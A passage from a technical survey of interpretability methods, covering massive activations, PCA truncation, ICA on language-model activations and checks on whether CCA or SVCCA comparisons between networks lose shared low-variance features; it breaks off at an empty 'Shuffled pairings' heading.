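In language models, some directions with small effects on a layer's output matter a lot. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final state into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Its singular values measure how far a change along each direction moves the logits. Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, replaced a text's values along them with their averages over other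 texts, and compared the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.

In all ten models tested, from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, changes along the smallest directions moved the logits less than random changes did. But on average they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss on the actual next token several times as much as random changes did.

Two ways of adding up the same differences explain this. If a change moves the logit of token $t$ by $\delta_t$, then

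$$D=\frac1V\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2,\qquad F=\frac12\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2.$$

$D$ is the squared distance that the logits move, ignoring any shift shared by all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. $F$ approximates the change in the prediction, where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. Nearly all pairs in $D$ involve implausible tokens, while $F$ depends almost entirely on the few plausible ones. If a model gives nearly equal probability to "cup" and "glass", a small change in the difference between their logits can change which one it ranks first. Xu found that the difference between the two leading candidates lies disproportionately along the smallest directions. Jolliffe's cloud-height example has the same structure.

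Xu also deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the unembedding's directions, starting with those with the smallest singular values. In every model, this raised the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions. But most of the excess loss came from a tenth of the texts, and Xu cites two studies in which removing such directions at the final layer barely changed task accuracy or the ranking of the top tokens.

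These results do not apply directly to PCA, because Xu ranked directions by the model's weights, not by the variance of its activations. Deletions were better in most models when the ranking rule also used activation variance, so variance is useful when combined with sensitivity, as the formula for $\Delta L$ implies. But Xu's findings suggest that a change with a small effect on a layer's values may not have a small effect on what the model does.

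### Massive activations

In many language models, keeping only the top principal components that explain 99% of the variance removes much more than small features, because a few coordinates account for almost all the variance. Researchers call the extreme values in these coordinates massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition: the largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. Massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates and on particular kinds of token, often the first in a text. In later layers, attention concentrates on those tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the activations of such a token point in nearly the same direction whatever the input, and keep that direction through later layers.

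A simple calculation shows how one coordinate can dominate. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons with variance one, and one coordinate also jumps to 8,000 on the first token of each 128-token text. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports values of about that size in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The jump adds a variance of

$$\tfrac1{128}\left(1-\tfrac1{128}\right)\times 8{,}000^2\approx 496{,}000,$$

compared with 4,096 for everything else. One direction then holds 99.2% of the variance, and a 99% cut keeps only that direction. It tells a reader little except which tokens come first.

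If the first principal component holds a share $w < 0.99$ of the variance, PCA that keeps 99% of the total variance keeps a share $(0.99-w)/(1-w)$ of the variance outside that component. The table applies this formula to measurements from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* on texts of up to 128 tokens. "Start marker" means the special token that some models add before a text.

| Model | First component's share, all tokens | Share without first and special tokens | Other variance kept by a 99% cut on all tokens |
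|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | None |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 43% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8% | 8.7% | 99% |

The same nominal threshold therefore amounts to a 70% cut on everything outside the first component in GPT-2, but removes all of it in Qwen. If two models mark the same tokens in this way and a cut leaves only the marking direction in each, SVCCA will give a score close to 1 even if the models represent the text quite differently.

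The choice of tokens can matter more than the choice of model. Leaving out the first token stops the top principal components from dominating the variance in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but if the input has no start marker, other tokens in Llama carry massive activations. Token choice may therefore explain why *Model Internal Sleuthing* found activation values no higher than 30 to 40 in the closely related Llama-3-8B, where PCA needed hundreds of components.

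Text length also affects the first component's share of the variance. With a few massive tokens per text, the ratio of the first component's variance to all other variance should fall roughly fourfold when texts become four times as long. In Pythia-160M, the component's share fell from 87.6% with 128-token texts to 66.6% with 512-token texts, so the ratio fell from 7.1 to 2.0. With 2,049-token texts, the share was 33%.

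### How normalisation changes the shares

Transformers usually normalise each token's activations before the next layer uses them, dividing them by their overall size. A massive token's activations then have about the same overall size as any other token's, so if such tokens make up 1% of the data, they can no longer account for most of the variance. Learned scaling factors after normalisation can still amplify some directions, but in Pythia-160M no single direction dominates after the final normalisation.

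*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also tested a public sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 that takes normalised activations as input. The autoencoder's error outside the first principal component, relative to the variance there, was 10.9 times its overall relative error on the original scale but only 1.03 times on the normalised scale. If the error along the first component is negligible, these ratios imply that normalisation reduced that component's share of the variance from about 91% to 3%.

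Removing extreme tokens has a similar effect. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, leaving out the 0.8% of tokens whose activations were more than five times the median length cut the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. The share also falls with depth in some models, such as Pythia-1.4B, where it was 93% in layer 12 and 11% in the last layer.

Vision transformers can have the same problem. In DINOv2, one component held 96.2% of the variance of the activations for image patches. The figure was 4% in a version trained with registers, which are extra tokens where the network can store intermediate results. A variance threshold could therefore keep very different numbers of directions in two networks of nearly the same design.

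Predictions clearly depend on the variance outside the dominant component. The same paper replaced a middle layer's activations in Qwen-2.5-7B with the output of sparse autoencoders and measured the model's loss in predicting text:

| Training of the autoencoder | Error, share of total variance | Error, share of variance outside the first component | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.040% | 32.3% | 2.505 |
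| First component set aside | 0.025% | 20.1% | 2.462 |
| Whitened activations | 0.096% | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| Extreme tokens left out of training | 31.5% | 25,329% | 2.866 |

Whitening more than doubled the total error but improved the predictions, because it reduced the error outside the first component. The other components hold only about 0.1% of the variance, so PCA that keeps 99% of the variance would discard them all. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, whitening barely reduced the error in these components, and predictions became slightly worse.

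The last row shows that massive tokens matter as well. An autoencoder trained without them reconstructed them so badly that the model's loss rose sharply. The dominant direction is useful to the network even though it carries little information about the text.

These results also mean that whether a feature counts as low-variance depends on how the activations are preprocessed. In raw Qwen activations, nearly every feature of the text lies in low-variance directions. After removing the extreme tokens or normalising the activations, many of those features may rank high. PCA is then less likely to discard them, though it could still discard features that are small compared with the others.

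### Which components other networks share

Chen and Bonner (2025) made the largest component-by-component measurement of what networks share, in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They split the activations of vision networks into principal components, kept every component, and tried to predict each one from the activations of other networks. A component's universality is the median, across those other networks, of the correlation between its predicted and actual values. They compared 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights, 19 with different architectures, and nine trained on different tasks, with about 229,000 components in all.

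Most components had scores near zero, even among networks that differed only in their starting weights, but the leading components usually scored high. This is the best evidence for truncation, because it suggests that a variance cut removes mostly private directions. Chen and Bonner suggest that the private directions may be left over from the starting weights or reflect solutions that only one network found. In the last layer examined in the networks trained on different tasks, distances between images along the 100 most universal components had a correlation of 0.37 with distances between the meanings of their captions. The correlation was zero for the 100 least universal components.

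However, a component's rank predicted its score imperfectly. Some of the top ten components scored as low as components ranked in the hundreds, and scores varied widely among components of similar rank. A variance cutoff therefore keeps some private directions and probably drops some shared ones.

The scores may also understate how much networks share along small directions. Chen and Bonner fitted the predictions on at most 872 images, while each of the 20 similar networks supplied about 1,830 dimensions. Suppose that a second network contains a component perfectly, but its activations have $p$ uncorrelated directions of equal variance and the fit uses only $n<p$ images. Choosing the shortest weights that fit the data recovers a share $n/p$ of the squared length of the true weights, on average. On new images, the expected correlation is then about

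$$\sqrt{n/p}=\sqrt{872/1{,}830}\approx 0.69,$$

although the component is perfectly shared. If variances differ, the method recovers directions of below-average variance even less well. Ridge regression, which Chen and Bonner used for the main results, also favours high-variance directions. They got similar results with unregularised regression and by matching dimensions one to one, but the first doesn't remove the shortage of images and the second misses features that are spread differently in the two networks. The low scores are good evidence that many small directions are hard to predict, but weaker evidence that they are private.

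*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 training runs of sparse autoencoders and found that many individual features seldom recurred, although the subspaces they spanned did recur. One-to-one matching can miss this kind of agreement, but CCA can find it because it compares subspaces.

A shared feature isn't necessarily useful, either. Chen and Bonner also found highly universal components in untrained networks. Random filters preserve some statistics of photographs, such as broad gradients of brightness, so even untrained networks can share features. Model-specific dimensions can still carry information. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that they were harder to interpret than universal ones and reflected perceptual properties of images more than concepts.

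Comparisons of weights also suggest that networks mainly share the leading directions. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. They rotated one network's activations to match the other's, then compared the principal directions of the weights applied to those activations. The directions matched only over the leading ranks, which accounted for almost all of the networks' performance.

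This supports the view that much of what distinguishes two networks is unimportant, but the ranking is again by weights, so a low-variance direction of activations can rank high if the weights on it are large. The rotation also minimises squared error, so it mainly fits high-variance directions and may align low-variance ones poorly.

By contrast, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found in brain recordings that people share dimensions of visual activity across nearly four orders of magnitude of rank, not just a few with high variance. Artificial networks need not behave like brains, but the finding shows that dimensions far down the ranking can be shared even when variance falls steeply. In network features, Sun and colleagues also found strong correlations between images and texts along low-variance directions, although only within the leading 64 components.

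The experiments with easy and hard features give a clearer example of a small shared feature. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks using representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between each network's activations for different inputs. By this measure, networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier tasks. But the networks trained on the same hard tasks could all give the right answers through a linear output layer, so their activations must all contain directions that separate the answers. With enough inputs, full CCA should find a strong correlation for each answer, while a score based on distances can miss it.

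The same doesn't follow for the steps that lead to an answer. A network can decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on by computing "at least one" and "both", then ruling out the second case. It can also compute "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then combine them. Lampinen and colleagues point out that networks that use different steps can discard different information, in which case no transformation completely recovers one representation from the other. Two such networks may both use low-variance directions in an earlier layer but share little along them. Removing those directions with PCA would lose useful features of each network but hardly affect a comparison between them.

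## Whether shared features of activations are non-Gaussian enough to find

Full CCA can show how many dimensions two networks share. SING and related methods can pick out individual features within those dimensions, but only if the features' values are clearly non-Gaussian. The methods also need enough inputs to distinguish real non-Gaussianity from chance.

### Why rare features stand out

The simplest case is a feature that is either on or off. If it is on for a share $q$ of inputs, its values have

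$$\text{skewness}=\frac{1-2q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},\qquad \text{excess kurtosis}=\frac{1}{q(1-q)}-6.$$

Neither formula contains the feature's variance, so two equally rare features are equally non-Gaussian even if one changes the activations much less than the other.

| Share of inputs with the feature on | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −2 |
| 21% | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 5.1 |
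| 1% | 9.8 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 995 |

At 1%, the active inputs lie about ten standard deviations above the mean, and the fourth power gives them nearly all the weight.

Most directions in a layer mix many features, and mixtures look more Gaussian than the features themselves. *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1984) proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) explains that the data points must have nearly the same length and lie nearly at right angles to each other. An equal mixture of 768 independent features, each on for 1% of inputs, has an excess kurtosis of only 0.12, so a direction that carries just one such feature should be easy to tell from the mixtures.

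### Components that match across languages and models

Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, provided good early evidence that ICA finds the same components in separately trained models. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) ran ICA separately on 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words in each of seven languages, then paired the resulting axes by their correlation over translated words. Many axes had the same meaning in every language, such as first names, ships and the sea, or meals. Axes from PCA matched poorly.

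They also tested how often the aligned embeddings matched an English word to its correct translation in five other languages. In a second version, they first randomly rotated and stretched each language's embeddings.

| Method | Original embeddings | After random rotation and stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, fitted to translation pairs | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Procrustes, fitted to translation pairs | 85.0% | 18.7% |
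| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Stretching changed the variance of every direction but hardly affected ICA's accuracy. A method for finding low-variance features needs this insensitivity to variance. But the gap between 19.5% and 85% suggests that separate ICA fits recover only part of what the embeddings share. On another set of embeddings, ICA reached 43% and PCA 2%.

ICA axes from BERT also lined up with those from the simpler English embeddings, as did axes from several image models, computed on 100,000 photographs. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that ICA would fail on embeddings with a Gaussian distribution, but they didn't encounter this problem.

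### ICA on language-model activations

Early studies of ICA on language models found no gain in interpretability over sparse autoencoders, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) attributes this partly to standard software that works poorly on activations. Liu and Han ran an improved version of FastICA, a common ICA algorithm, on activations from a million token positions in each layer of three models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

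They then measured excess kurtosis along three kinds of direction. Random directions were close to Gaussian, directions from public sparse autoencoders were clearly non-Gaussian, and ICA directions were the most non-Gaussian. The ICA result is expected because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The sparse autoencoder result is more informative because sparse autoencoder training doesn't reward kurtosis.

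To see whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han sampled 50 from each of the three models. Annotators labelled 127 of the 150 with high confidence. A second expert tested these labels on new sentences, fully supporting 121 and rejecting none. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "after" scored −22 on new sentences containing that word, and about −1 on the same sentences with "when" instead. The components therefore don't just reflect chance patterns in the million tokens used to find them.

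In the published list of sampled components, median excess kurtosis runs from about 17 in Gemma to about 24 in GPT-2, which is what an on–off feature active on 3% to 5% of tokens would have. Ten of the 150 components have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and only one of these received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. So near-Gaussian components may be both uncommon and hard to interpret, although the sample left out components on which the algorithm hadn't settled.

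Liu and Han also trained simple classifiers on a few components at a time to predict properties of a text, such as its topic. ICA components did about as well as features from public sparse autoencoders and consistently better than principal components. Non-Gaussianity was therefore a better guide than variance for finding directions that carry a recognisable concept.

### Features with nearly Gaussian values

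Some features that are not rare, such as how formal a text sounds or how bright a photograph is overall, depend on many small cues. If a layer adds up many such cues, the sum can have a Gaussian distribution, and SING would treat it as noise. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* points out that some projections "look nearly Gaussian for a reason". It suggests treating a projection as interesting if it is closer to Gaussian than a chance mixture would be, which is the opposite of SING's rule.

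A method that keeps only the most non-Gaussian components can drop smooth features even if they aren't exactly Gaussian. For example, a feature whose values spread evenly between two limits has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, so SING's version of the Jarque–Bera statistic is about 0.3, compared with 1,880 for a feature that is on for 1% of inputs. Such a method will drop the first feature, although ICA can find both with enough data.

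Liu and Han measured a related bias. For each component, they measured how many preceding tokens the model needed for the component to respond as it does with the full text. Components that needed more context tended to have lower kurtosis, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Selecting components for high kurtosis therefore favours detectors of single words and short phrases.

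Two language models that read the same text will almost inevitably share features for individual words. Features that depend on context are better evidence of whether the models process text in the same way, but a kurtosis ranking tends to place them lower.

### More features than dimensions

Many interpretability researchers expect a layer to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this as a reason to doubt ICA on activations, along with ICA's assumption that sources are independent. Liu and Han acknowledge that their method returns no more components than the layer has dimensions.

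Superposition also makes the features that ICA could return look more Gaussian. Suppose a layer has $d$ dimensions and $m$ independent features of equal variance, with directions spread evenly through the space. Along the direction of one feature, that feature contributes one unit of variance and all features together contribute $m/d$ units. The feature's share of the variance is therefore $d/m$. The excess kurtosis of a sum of independent parts is the sum of their own kurtosis values, each multiplied by the square of its share. If a single feature has excess kurtosis $\kappa$ and $d$ is large, this gives about

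$$\kappa\left(\frac{d}{m}\right)^2.$$

| Features per dimension | Correlation of the best linear readout with the feature | Excess kurtosis, feature on for 1% of inputs | Excess kurtosis, feature on for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95 | 995 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 24 | 249 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 3.8 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1 | 10 |

With ten features per dimension, a feature that is on for 1% of inputs is very hard to detect among the others, but a rarer one can still be detected. The sampled components' median kurtosis of about 20 is consistent with two features per dimension if each is on for 1% of tokens, or seven if each is on for 0.1%. We therefore can't infer the number of features per dimension from these measurements.

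Even when features stand out, ICA can't match more than $d$ of them in $d$ dimensions, because it makes its directions perpendicular after whitening. If ICA places one component exactly on a feature, all the others must be perpendicular to that feature.

Features also become harder to match across networks. If two networks pack the same features in unrelated ways, the best readouts of one feature in the two networks have a correlation of only about $d/m$, which is 0.1 with ten features per dimension. Liu and Han suggest future work on ICA variants that allow more components than dimensions.

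### Extreme tokens

Extreme tokens can distort kurtosis, just as a faulty brain measurement can. If one token in a million lies 100 standard deviations from the mean along some direction, it adds about 100 to that direction's excess kurtosis. The massive activations on first tokens also raise kurtosis. If every text has 128 tokens, a direction that only marks the first one has an excess kurtosis of 123. This direction would fill one component and do little harm, but extreme tokens that point in many different directions could fill many components.

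The choice of statistic makes a large difference. Liu and Han use a version of FastICA that averages the function $\log\cosh$, which grows only in proportion to the value. The token at 100 standard deviations adds about 0.0001 to that average. For activations, SING would probably need such a function in place of the Jarque–Bera statistic.

Liu and Han also rescale every token's activations to length one before fitting. On GPT-2 with a million tokens, this increased the number of layers where FastICA fully converged from 2 to 8 out of 12. Rescaling discards the overall size of each token's activations, and because it isn't a linear map, it can also change what CCA finds.

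### Non-Gaussian directions in pure noise

A search over many directions can find non-Gaussian ones in data that contain no features at all. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied samples of independent Gaussian noise in which the number of dimensions $p$ and the number of samples $n$ both grow. What a search can find depends on their ratio:

- If $p/n$ tends to infinity, then for any distribution whatsoever, some direction in the noise approximates it.
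- If $p/n$ tends to a positive constant, some non-Gaussian distributions can still appear, depending on the constant, but not all.
- If $p/n$ tends to zero, every direction looks Gaussian.

The results concern the data, not the search method, so changing the non-Gaussianity measure does not avoid the problem. The exception is directions that combine only a few of the $p$ variables, which always look Gaussian in the limit. A researcher could therefore restrict the search to small groups of neurons, but would then miss features spread over many.

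Zhou and Montanari (2022) study the middle case in more detail in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*, prove a more encouraging result for data that do contain non-Gaussian directions. A search can recover these directions, even if they have no more variance than the others, when $p/n$ is below a small constant and the directions are independent of the others and clearly less Gaussian. However, the proof assumes that the search finds the best direction, and the paper leaves an efficient algorithm for this to future work.

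These results describe the shape of the whole distribution, but kurtosis is much more sensitive to extreme values. One extreme value among a million hardly changes the shape but can dominate the mean fourth power, on which kurtosis depends. As in the earlier calculation for a layer of 4,096 neurons, a direction chosen to single out one input in Gaussian noise has an excess kurtosis of about $p^2/n$. A search by kurtosis therefore needs $n$ to be large compared with $p^2$, not just with $p$.

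| Directions searched | Inputs | $p/n$ | Excess kurtosis available in noise, $p^2/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (GPT-2 Small) | 1,000 | 0.77 | 590 |
| 768 (GPT-2 Small) | 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.6 |
| 2,304 (Gemma 2 2B) | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 5.3 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 1,678 |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 17 |

Most of the sampled GPT-2 and Gemma components are well above their noise levels. But with a million tokens from a layer of 4,096 neurons, some directions would have about the same kurtosis as the median Gemma component by chance. The true noise levels are also probably higher, because the tokens came from about 10,000 documents and so weren't independent.

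An algorithm can converge on accidental directions as readily as on real ones, so convergence is no evidence that a component is real. Liu and Han got FastICA to converge fully on 9 of GPT-2's 12 layers using only 1,000 tokens, one more layer than with a million. Their tests on new sentences are much better evidence that the components are real.

FastICA may also miss features when it has too few samples. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) hid one non-Gaussian direction in $d$-dimensional Gaussian data. With $d^2$ samples, about the fewest any efficient method needs, FastICA did no better than a random guess. With $d^4$ samples, it found the direction within a few steps. For GPT-2's 768 dimensions, $d^2$ is about 590,000 and $d^4$ is about 350 billion.

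Liu and Han nevertheless found meaningful components with a million tokens, probably because real layers contain features that are easier to find. By a rough signal-to-noise calculation, the number of samples FastICA needs to leave a random starting point falls with the square of the feature's excess kurtosis, and a layer has hundreds of strongly non-Gaussian directions instead of one. A shared feature that is only mildly non-Gaussian would not have this advantage.

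### Low-variance directions after whitening

Truncation leaves fewer directions to search, so it reduces chance non-Gaussianity as well as chance correlations in CCA. With 10,000 inputs, keeping 200 of 4,096 directions lowers $p^2/n$ from 1,678 to 4. A method meant to find low-variance features can't discard the low-variance directions. It has to whiten all of them, and directions that had the least variance before whitening then contribute as many chance patterns as those that had the most. The sampling problem that motivated truncation therefore returns, and it is worse for kurtosis than for correlations.

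Sampling error alone doesn't make low-variance features harder to find than high-variance ones, because ICA gives the same result however one stretches the data beforehand. But other errors do, including rounding. Many language models store activations in a 16-bit format that rounds values between 1 and 2 with a typical error of about 0.002. If a feature's standard deviation along its direction is about the same size, half of the variance in that direction is rounding error, even after whitening. This error is nearly Gaussian when summed over many neurons, so it reduces the feature's excess kurtosis to a quarter, for example from 95 to 24.

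Running ICA can also reintroduce PCA's dimension reduction unnoticed. When ICA fails to converge on a layer, Liu and Han halve the number of components and try again. Standard FastICA code keeps only as many leading principal directions as there are requested components when it whitens the data. On such layers, this would discard the low-variance half of the space before ICA starts.

Removing directions for a reason other than their variance is a safer way to narrow the search. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) examines whether a search can exclude directions known to contain only Gaussian noise without changing its target. For two networks, running CCA first would narrow the search in a similar way.

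### Starting points and computing cost

FastICA converges when one more iteration barely changes a component. A fit from another starting point might still produce different components, as happened with SING on brain data. Strongly non-Gaussian components are the most likely to recur across fits. Among nearly Gaussian ones, every rotation fits about equally well, so the result depends largely on chance. The agreement between languages and models in the experiments by Yamagiwa and colleagues is reassuring because both the data and the fits were separate.

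Even within a single fit, some components are unstable. Liu and Han found that a few slow or oscillating components could prevent a whole layer from passing the usual test, so they also accept a layer once 95% of its components have settled and mark the remaining components as unstable. On GPT-2 with a million rescaled tokens, this raised the number of accepted layers from 8 to 10 of 12.

*Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) warns that most algorithms of this type "scale badly with the dimension". Each FastICA iteration takes about $4np^2$ arithmetic operations for $n$ tokens and $p$ neurons, and Liu and Han's fits to GPT-2 averaged about 230 iterations per layer. With that many iterations, fitting a layer of 4,096 neurons on a million tokens would take about five minutes on a processor that sustains 50 trillion operations per second. With $p^2$ tokens, or about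 17 million, it would take almost an hour and a half. Repeating this larger fit from 100 starting points would take about six days for one layer of one network, although the runs could proceed in parallel.

That is still little computation compared with training a large collection of sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of several hundred, which used 4 to 16 billion training tokens per autoencoder and more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. The amount of computation is therefore a weaker objection to ICA on activations than the number of inputs it needs. SING would need additional computation for its joint fit.

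### Group ICA on language-model neurons

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied group ICA to language models. Brain researchers use this method to find patterns common to many people; Liu, Gao and colleagues treated neurons as brain locations and texts as people. They combined the activations of one model on 100 texts, extracted ten groups of neurons as templates, and looked for similar groups in separate fits to 100 other texts.

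GPT-2 produced many matches, up to 208 for one template on encyclopaedia articles, where a single text could contribute several matches. In the larger ChatGLM3-6B, no template had more than eight matches on any type of text. The team suspects that larger models spread their processing across more groups than ten components can capture. Short texts may also give unreliable fits because they have few tokens relative to the number of neurons.

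Switching off ten of the groups, which together contain less than 2% of GPT-2's neurons, reduced its accuracy at classifying news articles from 86% to 56%, while switching off a random 15% of neurons left it at 85%. But random neurons are a weak control, because the groups may contain neurons with unusually large activations. The method description includes whitening but no separate PCA step. However, standard FastICA code normally reduces the data to ten principal directions before extracting ten components.

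A later method by some of the same researchers, *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), does run PCA before ICA. It compares different models to detect whether one developer copied another's. The researchers ran each model on ten texts, reduced its activations to 64 principal directions, and used ICA to find 64 groups of neurons. They then averaged the activity of each group, correlated it with that of every group in the other model, and took the highest average correlation as the score.

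| Models | Relationship | Linear CKA | FNF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | One fine-tuned from the other | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | Common origin, 700 billion further training tokens | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family, different size | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.37 | 0.30 |
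| Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B | Different families | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B | Different families | 0.91 | 0.32 |

The score separates related from unrelated models better than CKA does in these examples. But its low values for unrelated models don't show that they share few features. Like SING, the method looks for patterns that are non-Gaussian across neurons rather than across inputs. Averaging a group's activity also ignores how strongly each neuron contributes, and the PCA step keeps only 64 of the 4,096 directions in a model such as LLaMA2-7B.

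## How to test a comparison for lost features

Researchers can usually check whether truncation has removed shared features from a comparison, because they can run many more inputs through both networks. The simplest check is to repeat the comparison at other cutoffs. Other checks use new inputs, shuffled pairings, planted features or changes to the networks' activations.

### Varying the cutoff

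Published cutoffs differ widely. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) keeps 50 dimensions for CCA and 10 for SVCCA. *When Neural Networks Using Different Sensors Create Similar Features* (2021) keeps 99.99% of the variance, deliberately keeping the "noisy" low-variance components. A score at a single cutoff doesn't show how much the result depends on the cutoff, so it's better to compute the score at many cutoffs and plot it against the number of directions kept. The share of variance is a worse axis because the same share can leave one direction in one model and hundreds in another.

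The mean canonical correlation is a poor choice for the vertical axis, since the number of correlations in the average changes with the cutoff. The sum of squared correlations, minus its chance level, avoids this problem. With $k$ directions kept in each network and $n$ inputs, it is

$$E(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i^2-\frac{k^2}{n-1}.$$

If the curve levels off well before the usual cutoff, the cutoff probably removes few features that the networks share. If the curve is still rising at the cutoff, shared features are being removed.

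The curve is reliable only with many inputs. Suppose two layers of 4,096 neurons share one feature perfectly and nothing else. With 10,000 inputs, the feature raises $E$ at full width by only about 0.35, which is roughly one standard deviation of the chance variation. With 200,000 inputs, it raises $E$ by 0.96, and the standard deviation is 0.03.

Plots of only the strongest correlation are easy to misread, because adding directions can never lower that correlation on the inputs used for fitting. In *Improved Interpretability of Brain-Behavior CCA With Domain-Driven Dimension Reduction*, keeping 62 brain components instead of 100 lowered the first canonical correlation from 0.674 to 0.625. It would likely have fallen somewhat even if the 38 dropped components contained only noise.

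Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, ran a more informative test, varying the number of brain components they kept in data from brain scans and behavioural measures of 20,000 people. The correlation rose until they kept about 20 to 40 components, then levelled off. With so many people, chance contributes little, so the later components probably added nothing to the strongest association, though they could still contain weaker ones.

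Abdelaleem and colleagues suggest running the sweep with both PCA and regularised CCA, scoring each on new data. In their simulations, regularised CCA scored highest with as many dimensions as there were shared signals, and PCA scored highest with as many as there were shared and private signals combined. The difference between these two numbers of dimensions estimates how many private signals PCA has to keep along with the shared ones. The estimate works only if the data have a limited number of signals, which may not be true of a network layer.

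A quicker test is to stretch some directions of a layer, shrink others and run SVCCA again. If the score changes a lot, the result depends on which directions the PCA cutoff keeps. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports SVCCA scores of 0.97 to 0.99 after such rescaling, apparently a small drop from a perfect match. Rescaling that moves a shared feature across the cutoff can change the score much more, as in the earlier example, where it went from 0 to 1.

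### Correlations on new inputs

A researcher can test whether a matched pair of directions is real by fitting the weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ on one set of inputs and computing the correlation between $Xa_i$ and $Yb_i$ on another. The means, the principal directions and any ridge penalty must also come from the first set. Unrelated directions then have an expected correlation of about zero, however wide the layers are.

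*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* repeated an analysis that linked brain connectivity to symptoms and found canonical correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, but both fell to about zero on held-out people. The original analysis had about 1.3 people per variable. The replication also chose its 150 connectivity measures from about 30,000 by their correlation with symptoms in the same people, which inflated the result further. Any selection of neurons or layers should therefore use only the inputs set aside for fitting.

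Helmer and colleagues found that held-out correlations underestimate the true value about as much as ordinary estimates overestimate it, because the fitted weights contain errors. The true value therefore lies between the two estimates, and a wide gap between them means there are too few inputs. In 100 published analyses of brain and behaviour, the number of people per variable alone predicted the reported correlations with an $R^2$ of 0.83.

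For a true correlation of 0.3, Helmer and colleagues recommend about 50 samples per variable, counting the variables in both datasets. At that size, CCA detects the association at least 90% of the time and estimates its strength and weights with at most 10% error. Two layers of 4,096 neurons each would need about 410,000 inputs. The detection threshold given earlier is only about 50,000, so CCA can detect a shared feature with far fewer inputs than it needs to identify the feature's direction accurately. However, their simulations included only associations with at least half the variance of an average principal component. They note that associations with less variance might be impossible to distinguish from noise, but this is much more likely in brain scans than in activations that a computer can reproduce exactly.

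Some researchers already score network comparisons on held-out data. *Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models on Children's Speech and Infant Vocalizations* (2024) compares layers with labels for about 30,000 speech sounds, fitting projection-weighted CCA on nine tenths of the data and scoring it on the rest. *SharedSAE* (2026) learns one dictionary for four language models and measures how well its features agree across models on 100,000 held-out text positions. Among 27,514 features that fire in at least two models, the median correlation was 0.89. Because the correlation is computed separately for each feature, those with little variance count as much as any other.

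Text should be split by document, since neighbouring tokens resemble each other. Using several random splits also helps to expose numerical problems. When Soares and colleagues computed SVCCA and PWCCA on batches not much larger than the layer's width, the results varied between batches and the calculation sometimes failed.

If full CCA finds a pair of directions that correlates strongly on new inputs and SVCCA doesn't, truncation has removed a shared feature. If neither finds one, the networks may share no further features, or there may be too few inputs to detect them.

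### Shuffled pairings

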